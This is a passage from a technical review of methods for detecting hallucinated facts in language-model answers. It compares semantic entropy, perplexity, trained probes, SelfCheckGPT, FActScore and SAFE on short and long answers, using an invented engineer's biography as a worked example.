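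Among the methods that need no training, the best choice depended on the model. Perplexity beat self-evaluation on both Llama models but did worse on both Qwen models. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and the ranking may change again with much larger ones.

The result for semantic entropy is the hardest to reconcile with earlier research. Semantic entropy did worse than length-normalised entropy on all four models, and worse than lexical similarity, which only counts shared words. The mix of questions probably explains part of this. Two of the eight sets are multiple choice, where an answer can be just an option label. Grouping answers by meaning makes little difference when their wording hardly varies, and an entailment model may have trouble telling one label from another. Only TriviaQA and TruthfulQA consist of open factual questions, the kind most research on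 short answers used.

The number of samples may also have mattered. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, compared with 39 for ten, so many right and wrong answers will have the same score.

Oddly, the probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.810 on Llama 3.1 8B, far above the 0.625 of semantic entropy itself, possibly because entropy computed from five samples is a noisy estimate. A probe trained on many questions could average out much of that noise, or it could pick up related signs of difficulty. The probe's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3 8B and disappeared on Llama 3.2 3B.

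Sampling several answers also consistently took more computation than reusing information from one. Li and colleagues compared computation and AUROC on Llama 3.2 3B and found that the extra computation helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code.

### Comparing scores across datasets

Janiak et al. and Li et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini to mark its answers. Four detectors appear in both papers, but their ranking by AUROC differs between the two.

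| Detector | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.617 | 0.661 |

Janiak and colleagues averaged over three question sets without passages, took ten samples and counted refusals as errors. Li and colleagues averaged over eight sets, took five samples and left out abstentions. Li and colleagues' questions can't simply have been harder for every detector, because perplexity and length-normalised entropy did better on them. Neither paper varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in scores.

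Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, rather than the detector alone. They would compare scores from two benchmarks directly only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in several respects:

- what counts as an error, and which labels are available
- whether the label applies to a whole answer, a claim or a stretch of text
- how the experimenter converts the detector's output into those labels
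- the metric
- the mix of examples

Besides natural and constructed errors, Belikova and Rykov describe "semi-natural" ones, which a model makes under conditions chosen to cause mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, withheld the passages that accompany SQuAD questions. Belikova and Rykov warn that such tests overrepresent the kinds of error that the conditions induce.

The proportion of errors in a test set can also make results misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the correct verdicts of two automatic measures overlapped by more than 80% on two sets of dialogues. But both measures had labelled every response a hallucination, and the sets contained so many hallucinations that this label was often correct.

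Counting a reversed ranking as a success can also inflate AUROC scores. Li and colleagues' main table contains more than 500 AUROC scores, and none is below 0.5, although more than a dozen are between 0.50 and 0.51. At least a few would probably fall below 0.5 if that were possible, so Li and colleagues may have counted reversed rankings as successes, as Orgad and colleagues did with their probes. Janiak and colleagues' AUROC tables show the same pattern. If both groups did this, their weakest detectors look better than they would in use, where someone has to decide in advance whether a high score means a right or a wrong answer.

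Comparisons are even harder when a detector has to mark which part of a text is wrong. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction against annotations that marked the error by character, word, entity or sentence, using the usual metric for each, and the score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

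## Splitting a long answer into claims that can be checked

A single label of right or wrong works for an answer that makes one claim. But an explanation of a drug might correctly describe what the drug treats and how it works, yet give the wrong dose. A single label would either accept the wrong dose or reject the correct parts along with it, and wouldn't show where the mistake is.

A single right-or-wrong label becomes less useful as answers get longer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 34.7 separate facts in each short biography written by ChatGPT. If each of 35 facts independently had a 95% chance of being right, all 35 would be right only about 17% of the time (0.95^35). Most biographies would then be labelled "wrong", whether they contained one error or were largely invented.

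### Five units of error

Take an invented biography of the engineer behind the imaginary Calder Street Bridge:

> Edith Harrow was a Scottish engineer born in 1852. She designed the Calder Street Bridge, which opened in 1887. She later taught in Leeds and died there in 1921.

The biography contains two errors. The bridge opened in 1894, and Harrow died in York. How much of the biography is wrong depends on the unit used to count errors.

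| Unit | What gets a label | Wrong units | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The whole text | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | Each sentence | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Claim | Each statement of one piece of information | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Entity | Each name or date | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Token | Each word, if every word is one token | 2 of 29 | 7% |

The eight claims are that Harrow was Scottish, was an engineer, was born in 1852, designed the bridge, taught in Leeds, died in Leeds and died in 1921, and that the bridge opened in 1887. The entity labels miss the error about where she died because the wrong word is "there", which is neither a name nor a date. "Leeds" is correct as the place where she taught.

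A system that decides whether to show a reply needs a label for the whole response, while one that highlights mistakes needs labels for tokens or entities. Sentences are easy for a program to find, but they often mix true and false material. In Min and colleagues' data, about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. A token such as "1887" is neither true nor false by itself, but someone can look up a claim without the rest of the text.

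### Sentence and token labels before 2022

Researchers were using these finer labels to mark errors within sentences by 2020, before short-answer methods such as P(True) and semantic entropy existed.

Maynez and colleagues had three people mark the unsupported words in each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of news articles. The annotators separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add information that is not in it. In 73% to 79% of the machine-written summaries, all three agreed on at least one hallucinated word. The figure was 77% even for the summaries written by BBC journalists, because journalists often add background knowledge to an article's opening line.

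In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to predict whether the source supports each token of a translation or summary. They had little labelled text for training, so they deleted words from correct sentences, had the language model BART fill the gaps, and labelled the words that differed from the original as hallucinated. The detector's F1 ranged from 0.42 to 0.66 on six test sets. Bilingual annotators also found tokens harder to label than whole sentences. Their agreement was about 0.56 for tokens and 0.67 for sentences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

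*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) then labeled entities in 800 machine-written summaries. HaDes, a 2022 dataset with token labels, is closer to the setting of this report because its task, as Qi and colleagues describe it, supplies no reference text. Its makers altered Wikipedia passages and paid online workers to label the tokens, according to *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025). *UHGEval* (2023) objects that such alterations produce a different mix of errors from the one in a model's free output. HaluEval's constructed answers have the same weakness.

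Splitting a text into small facts is an even older practice. Min and colleagues compare their units to those that Nenkova and Passonneau used in 2004 to judge the content of summaries. Fact-verification researchers had also been checking single claims against Wikipedia since at least 2018.

After 2022, detectors had to check whole paragraphs that chat models wrote without a source document. Most earlier outputs came with one, and the summaries that Maynez and colleagues marked were one sentence long. Detectors now needed either evidence from elsewhere or some sign of the model's uncertainty. Research on fact verification offered ways to find evidence, and research on short answers offered ways to measure uncertainty. The new models could also split a text into claims and judge each one when instructed to, which made it practical to check thousands of long answers.

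### SelfCheckGPT: comparing sentences with fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the comparison of samples to whole passages. The model writes a passage and then 20 more from the same prompt, at a temperature of 1. A checking program takes each sentence $i$ of the first passage and compares it with each of the $N$ samples. In the version that worked best, ChatGPT reads a sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the error score is the average:

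$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

The sentence giving 1887 as the Calder Street Bridge's opening date would score 0.75 if 15 of 20 samples gave a different date, and 0 if all 20 repeated 1887. Likewise, semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer is "Sydney".

In the test, GPT-3 wrote passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as entirely false, 33.1% as partly false and 27.0% as accurate. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two tasks. Unlike with AUROC, the chance level depends on the task, because a random order scores roughly the share of sentences the detector is meant to find. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label.

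| Error score | Sentences with any error | Entirely false sentences, leaving out wholly invented passages | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability, negated | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| Rarity of the sentence's rarest word in the samples | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction, judged by an entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
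| Support, judged by ChatGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The 93.4 is less impressive given that a random order scores 73.0. It was much harder to find the entirely false sentences in passages that also contained some truth, though every method beat chance.

With about eight sentences per passage and 20 samples, ChatGPT has to make about 160 judgements per passage, which Manakul and colleagues concede is "quite computationally heavy". With four samples, it has to make only 32, and the correlation for passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. They suggest the entailment model as the practical compromise.

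When they replaced the model's 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so one reliable paragraph was better evidence than all 20 samples. They also acknowledge that one sentence can contain both true and false information. Both faulty sentences in the Harrow biography would be labeled "partly false", and a reader couldn't tell from that label that Harrow did design the bridge.

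### FActScore: checking atomic facts against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues score the claims instead, which they call atomic facts. An atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a response $y$, and $C$ is a trusted source, the score of the response is the share of its facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

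The Harrow biography scores 6/8, or 75%. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all its responses, leaving out refusals. It measures how many of the facts are supported by a chosen source, which may differ from how many are true. Using it this way assumes that there is no dispute over whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well.

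Min and colleagues asked three systems to "Tell me a bio of" each of 183 people. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split the biographies into individual facts, and people corrected the splits. Other people then checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. This work cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic versions. These give a language model the fact followed by "True or False?", a prompt closely based on P(True). Some also include passages from the person's Wikipedia page.

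| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI, which uses web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore from human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Estimate by ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Estimate by ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Estimate by a small LLaMA model with passages and a second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

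Without evidence, ChatGPT labeled most claims as true, including many false ones that it had written itself. Giving it passages as evidence brought its estimates much closer to the human scores. The second check, used with LLaMA, hides each token of a fact in turn and measures how well text from Wikipedia predicts it. A fact counts as supported only if it passes both checks. The second check helps when the judging model relies on an association instead of the passage. For example, LLaMA labeled the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian as true, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

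The paper reports an error of less than 2% for its automatic score, but that figure uses the most accurate version of the score for each system. No single version came that close on all three. An accurate average is useful for comparing models, but a detector has to be right about each claim, and false alarms and missed errors can cancel out in an average. LLaMA's estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were closer than ChatGPT's, yet ChatGPT was better at identifying the individual facts that lacked support, with an F1 of 87.5 against 83.2 on InstructGPT's biographies and 80.2 against 70.5 on ChatGPT's.

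Min and colleagues also applied a version of SelfCheckGPT to single facts. Its F1 was 66.0 on InstructGPT's biographies and 48.4 on ChatGPT's. Marking every fact unsupported would have scored higher, at 71.4 and 58.3. When given Wikipedia passages, the same small LLaMA model scored 78.7 and 61.9. Min and colleagues suggest that SelfCheckGPT did better in its original paper because that paper used better-known subjects.

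Facts later in a biography were less often right, a pattern that short answers can't show. Min and colleagues suggested that models may put widely known facts first, or that early mistakes may lead to later ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed in controlled experiments that longer responses are less accurate. They attributed this mainly to models running out of facts they can reliably recall, rather than to earlier mistakes or the length of the text itself.

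A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues found support elsewhere on the web for three of 30 such claims about little-known people. One concerned the publication of a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention.

### LongFact and SAFE: web search and missing facts

In 2024, Jerry Wei and co-authors addressed the limits of relying on a single encyclopedia by introducing LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long answers on many topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE has a language model split a response into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. The model then drops irrelevant claims, searches Google for the rest and decides whether the results support each one. Bang and colleagues report that the judging model is GPT-3.5. They consider SAFE well suited to checking answers against current information, though it can't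 test whether a model has departed from its training data, which would require a fixed source.

FActScore measures only precision, the share of stated facts that have support, so a model can raise its score by writing less. The first sentence of the Harrow biography would score 100% alone. The LongFact measure, F1@K, also takes account of recall by setting a number $K$ of supported facts that a reader would want. With $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported facts,

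$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Suppose a reader wants eight facts about Harrow. The full biography's precision and recall are both 6/8, so it scores 0.75. The first sentence alone has three correct facts and no errors, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/8, and it scores 0.55.

The choice of $K$ greatly affects the score. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 when $K$ was 64 and 66.4 when it was 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. If those averages described a single response, it would contain about 39 supported facts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the results show that a model that makes few mistakes can score poorly because it writes too little. The measure also gives every supported fact the same weight, so a biography of a queen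 that omits how she came to the throne can score as well as one that includes it.

Each claim requires at least one search, so a response with 40 claims requires 40 or more. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more factual long answers, replaced Google with a program that searches Wikipedia, partly to save money. The resulting counts had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The choice of evidence therefore mattered more for unsupported claims, which are the ones a detector is meant to find.

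### Turning each claim into short questions

Farquhar and colleagues made long answers resemble the short ones for which they had designed semantic entropy. One might instead generate each sentence of a biography again and compare the versions, but a new version might discuss the person's family where the original discussed a career. The two would differ in meaning even if the model knew both facts. Their procedure avoids this by fixing what each new answer is about:

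1. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model gives three short answers to each question, with the text before the claim in its prompt.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes their semantic entropy.
5. The claim's error score is the average entropy over its six questions.

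For the claim that the Calder Street Bridge opened in 1887, one question might be "When did the bridge open?" Suppose the answers are 1887, 1901 and 1879. With the original claim, two of the four items agree and the other two stand alone, so the entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 \ln 0.25) = 1.04$$

The highest possible entropy for four items is ln 4, or 1.39. But another question might be "What did Harrow design?", and the model could give the same correct answer every time. If only two of the six questions concerned the date and the other four had an entropy of zero, the average would fall to 0.35. Farquhar and colleagues report that poorly aimed questions were the main source of the procedure's errors.

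They also had to loosen the test for grouping answers. Two answers counted as equivalent if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, whereas the test for single sentences required entailment in both directions. GPT-4's responses often gave no answer, so they assigned the maximum entropy to any question for which more than half the responses contained words such as "unknown" or "not available".

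"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested semantic entropy on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from 21 biographies GPT-4 wrote of people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The version of P(True) did slightly better only when a system rejected more than 20% of the claims. The test is small, and claims from the same biography may share errors, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on thousands of short questions.

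The procedure also takes many requests. Each claim takes two requests for questions and 18 for answers. At about seven claims per biography, checking one paragraph takes more than 140 requests, compared with one to write it.

The parts of the four methods came from different places.

| Method | Unit | Shared with short-answer research | Shared with fact verification or the evaluation of summaries | Work for one biography |
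|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | Repeated sampling | Testing whether one text supports another | 20 samples and about 160 judgements |
| FActScore, automatic | Claim | True-or-false prompt | Splitting and finding evidence in Wikipedia | About 26 to 41 checks against passages |
| SAFE | Claim | Little | Splitting and searching for evidence | At least one web search per relevant claim |
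| Semantic entropy for paragraphs | Claim | Short questions, sampling and grouping by meaning | Splitting and writing questions about a text | More than 140 requests |

Another technique from summarisation was to write questions about a text. *FEQA* (2020) used them to test whether a summary was faithful to its article. Maynez and colleagues tried a similar test, but its scores correlated at only 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for an entailment model. One reason was that the program writing the questions could miss the false details in a summary. For a summary with invented details about a collapsed coal mine, it asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the same answer as the summary.

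### How the cuts change the score

The main objection to claim-level scores is that text does not come already separated into claims. As Belikova and Rykov argue, how a program splits and filters claims determines both what it checks and the denominator of the score.

The same Harrow biography can get different scores depending on how a program splits it into claims. If the program keeps "Harrow was a Scottish engineer born in 1852" as one claim and "Harrow died in Leeds in 1921" as another, there are five claims, three of them true, and the score falls from 75% to 60%. If it adds "The Calder Street Bridge is a bridge" and "Harrow was a teacher" to the original eight claims, the score rises to 80%.

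Such padding occurs in real data. In a biography of Ylona Garcia, the facts listed for one sentence include "ASAP is a TV show", which counted as much as the fact that she had appeared in it. When people revised the facts InstructGPT had produced, they split 18% of them further and merged 34%. Min and colleagues still considered the automatic lists close enough to human ones to use unrevised in their estimates.

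Research groups also seem to split answers into claims of different sizes. The biographies in Min and colleagues' paper contain roughly one fact for every four words. Those in Farquhar and colleagues' paper average 442 characters and about seven claims, or one claim for every ten words or so. The comparison is rough because the biographies came from different models, but an error rate per claim probably doesn't measure the same thing in both papers.

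Filtering out irrelevant facts can matter even more. FActScore counts these facts in the total but gives them no credit. They include facts that elaborate on a false claim and text that PerplexityAI copied from unrelated search results. If we recalculate the human-labelled scores without them, InstructGPT's score rises from 42.5% to 49.5%, ChatGPT's from 58.3% to 64.5% and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to 85.4%. PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21.

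Claims can also lose their meaning when a program takes them out of context. A reader can't check "She died there in 1921" until "she" and "there" are replaced with names. A claim that makes sense alone can still mislead. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one model described the actor William Estes. "William Estes is an actor" is true, but it doesn't help someone asking about John. Adding context can make a correct detail look wrong. If a program rewrites a claim as "Edith Harrow, who designed the Calder Street Bridge, died in 1921", a mistake about the bridge would make a correct date look wrong.

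To supply missing context, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, whereas Farquhar and colleagues put the preceding text into the prompt. They agreed with how their program had split the text in every case, but they checked only 150 claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT and attributed 7% to claims that depended on context. In 70%, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence. For simple biographies, finding the evidence may therefore be a bigger problem than splitting the text.

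A researcher can also use the same splitting program for every model, which makes comparisons fairer, though individual scores may still be wrong. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts per response and the refusal rate with the score, so that readers can see when a model has gained precision by writing less.

A detector can also label the original text without splitting it into claims. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and flags those above a threshold. The paper computes F1 over tokens rather than whole answers. If a detector flagged "opened in 1887" and "there" in the Harrow biography, only two of its four flagged words would be wrong, so its F1 would be 0.67 even though it had found both errors.

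People disagree about these boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks with the majority view of the others on 154 English texts. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted shared characters but 0.29 when the marked stretches had to match exactly. They propose a measure that counts a detector's flag as correct if it lies wholly within an error an annotator marked. A detector is then not penalized for flagging "1887" where an annotator marked "opened in 1887", but it also gets a perfect score for flagging a single character of each error.

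## Whether detectors built on short answers work on long ones

After a long answer is split into claims or names, a detector has to rank those pieces by how likely they are to be wrong. Methods that need no training, such as semantic entropy, may work less well on a date in the middle of a paragraph than on a date that is the whole answer. A probe trained on short answers may have learned something that doesn't apply to long ones. Obeso and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2025, using the same models for short and long answers.

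### Labelling the names and dates in a long answer

Five open models wrote long answers to prompts from LongFact and from LongFact++, a set ten times larger that Obeso and colleagues built. LongFact++ covers specialised topics, famous people, research citations and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer and searched the web for evidence on each one. It labelled each of these entities "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. To be labelled "Supported", an entity had to be correct in its sentence as well as real. In the invented biography of Edith Harrow, "1887" is a real year, but it would count as hallucinated because the bridge opened in 1894.

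Claims lose their place in the text when a program rewrites them, but entities keep theirs, so every token gets a label and a probe can score each token as the model writes it. The drawback is that some errors are in how real things are related. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" could be false even though the academy and the year both exist. In such cases the annotating model often marked the whole phrase.

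The probe reads activations from a layer near the end of the network and gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. The score of an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and an average over all the tokens would dilute the warning. The training loss includes the same rule:

$$L = (1-\omega) \sum_{i} w_i \, \text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

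BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises probabilities that are far from their labels. The first sum covers every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside an entity, and the second covers every entity $s$. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and later focuses on the most informative one in each entity.

A second version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the language model's layers. These adapters can change what the model writes. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding the penalty removed that loss and barely reduced detection performance.

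### Scores on long and short answers

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench, a set of medical questions that call for long answers, was not part of the training data. Entropy here means the spread of probabilities for the next token.

| Error score | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | HealthBench, 8B | HealthBench, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
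| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The three untrained scores were 0.10 to 0.20 lower on LongFact than on TriviaQA, and the probes were 0.06 to 0.08 lower. On short answers from the smaller model, plain entropy beat the linear probe, so someone who tested only on TriviaQA might have seen little reason to train a probe.

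The TriviaQA column overstates how well the detectors work on short answers, though. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removed the questions that the model gets right only some of the time, on which even correct answers tend to have high entropy. Janiak and colleagues, who did not filter their questions this way, measured 0.76 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three short-answer sets, which is only 0.04 above its LongFact score in the table. The two experiments differ in other ways, but much of the apparent drop from short to long answers may come from the filter.

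The version of semantic entropy in the table is also simpler than the procedure Farquhar and colleagues designed for paragraphs. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten short continuations and grouped them by meaning. The continuations of "The bridge opened in" should all be years, but those of "She also designed" might correctly name several different bridges, which would make the entropy high without any error. Farquhar and colleagues wrote specific questions about each claim to avoid this problem, so the figure of 0.71 is little indication of how their full procedure would have done.

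The drop in performance from short to long answers was larger when the researchers asked each model, in a follow-up question, whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and extra training on the task barely helped. For the long answers, they used only sentences in which the labelled entities were all right or all wrong, so sentences that mixed the two can't explain the drop.

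### Moving a trained probe between lengths

The main table can't show whether probes trained on short answers work on long ones, or the reverse, because the probes were trained on both. Their training data included 2,000 TriviaQA answers from the 8B model and 1,000 from the 70B model.

In a separate experiment, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either TriviaQA (short answers) or LongFact (long text) alone, with varying amounts of data, and tested each probe on both. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. When tested on long text, the probes trained on short answers improved with more data but stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long text at every amount.

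A loss of 0.10 would cancel most of the benefit of a probe. If the probes trained on long text scored about 0.85 here, as in the main table, the probes trained on short answers would have scored about 0.75. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.76.

This is the most direct evidence, but it comes from one model, one kind of probe and one source of short answers. TriviaQA differs from LongFact in subject and style as well as length, and the filter had left only the clearest TriviaQA cases. A probe trained on a wider range of short questions might transfer better.

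Transfer between models was much easier. A probe with adapters, trained on one model's answers, usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when its model read text written by another. Such a probe can't measure the second model's uncertainty during writing, because it has only the text and its own model's activations while reading it. It may be using information its model has stored about the subject, or it may have learned patterns typical of invented details. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

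### How far to trust the labels

A person checked 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The annotating model found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labeled every planted error it marked, and missed the other 175 because it did not mark them. Detectors are tested only on marked entities, so natural errors that the model failed to mark would drop out of the results without lowering any detector's score.

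The false flags could matter more. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 entities are false. At the rates above, the annotating model would correctly flag 161 of the 200 false ones and wrongly flag 126 of the 800 true ones, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken. If those mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.78, yet the adapter probes scored about 0.90. Either the annotating model makes fewer false flags on ordinary answers, or some of its mistakes follow a pattern that the probes learned from their training labels. The untrained scores could not have learned such a pattern, so part of the probes' lead may come from predicting Claude's labels, including its mistakes.

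When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01, which is evidence against a large effect. But the two annotating models are closely related, so they may miss the same errors or wrongly flag the same correct claims.

### What a reader of one answer would get

At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the adapter probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones in long answers. In an answer with 100 entities, ten of them false, a probe would catch seven of the false ones, miss three, and wrongly flag nine true ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken. At the same threshold, semantic entropy would catch only three or four of the ten on LongFact.

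A system also could not use these flags to decide whether an answer is safe to show. If each correct entity independently has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged, an entirely correct answer with 40 entities has about a 1.5% chance of getting no flags (0.9 to the 40th power). A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce false flags but miss more errors.

Even on short questions, the probes were less useful in practice than the TriviaQA column suggests. In one trial on SimpleQA, the system stopped Llama 3.3 70B and abstained whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that losing about half the correct answers makes the approach impractical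 for now.

### Testing claims instead of entities

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, kept the claim as the unit of analysis. Llama 3 8B answered LongFact prompts, split its own answers into claims and checked each against Google results, much as SAFE does. A first sample of 200 answers yielded 2,394 supported claims and 223 hallucinated ones. The researchers then compared all the hallucinated claims with an equal number of supported ones.

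Qin and colleagues found that token probability and entropy did not reliably beat guessing, whether averaged over the whole claim, its least certain tokens, or the tokens in its names and dates. They call these measures "internal states", but their finding is about the model's output probabilities. A probe on the model's activations did considerably better.

Qin and colleagues' explanation is that a claim's probability reflects the model's confidence in the wording, not in whether the claim is correct. That doesn't explain why perplexity reached 0.76 on LongFact in the other experiment, which used a similar model. The results may differ because Obeso and colleagues scored words in the original answer, whereas Qin and colleagues appear to have scored the claims as the model restated them. When a model restates claims with its original answer in context, it can assign as high a probability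 to a false claim as to a true one.

The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims caught. Guessing scores 50%. The figures aren't comparable with AUROC. The last column gives the accuracy of detectors trained on LongFact and tested on claims from biographies.

| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Biographies, trained on LongFact |
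|---|---|---|---|
| Probability stated by the model | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, with 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% | – |
| "True" or "False" | 69.9% | 72.3% | – |
| "True" or "False" after reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 80.9% | – |

Asking a model to reason before giving a verdict worked slightly better on LongFact than a trained probe, though the probe needs far less computation per claim. A model fine-tuned to answer "True" or "False" on labelled claims beat both. Similar training had given Obeso and colleagues almost no improvement, perhaps because their models had to judge whole sentences that depended on the surrounding conversation.

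RATE-FT, the method Qin and colleagues propose, extends ordinary fine-tuning by also training the model to explain each verdict after giving it and to answer a question about each claim. For the false claim that the Calder Street Bridge opened in 1887, the model might learn to answer "When did the Calder Street Bridge open?" with "1894". On LongFact, the score fell to 77.5% without the questions and to 77.9% without the explanations. RATE-FT also scored about three points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on each of three other models.

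Some of that gain could come from the model learning new facts. The paper describes dividing the claims, not the prompts, into training and test sets. If claims from the same answer ended up in both sets, practice questions about the training claims could have taught the model facts it needed for the test claims.

### Why long answers are harder

Length by itself seems to matter little. Qin and colleagues grouped LongFact answers by length and found that RATE-FT scored 77.6% on answers under 500 tokens, 80.9% on those between 500 and 1,000, and 78.0% on longer ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested detectors on MATH, a set of math problems whose solutions take several steps but end in one result. Semantic entropy over that result had an AUROC of 0.85 with the 8B model and 0.79 with the 70B model, well above its LongFact scores. Comparing samples can evidently work on a long answer when the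 answer ends in a single claim.

The number of claims is a better explanation. In a short answer, the question already determines what the next words must be about, so uncertainty about those words is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, the model can also choose what to mention next, so its probabilities are more spread out even when what it says is true. This affects perplexity, entropy and sampled continuations. It should affect probes less, because they can be trained to ignore that kind of uncertainty, and their performance did drop less.

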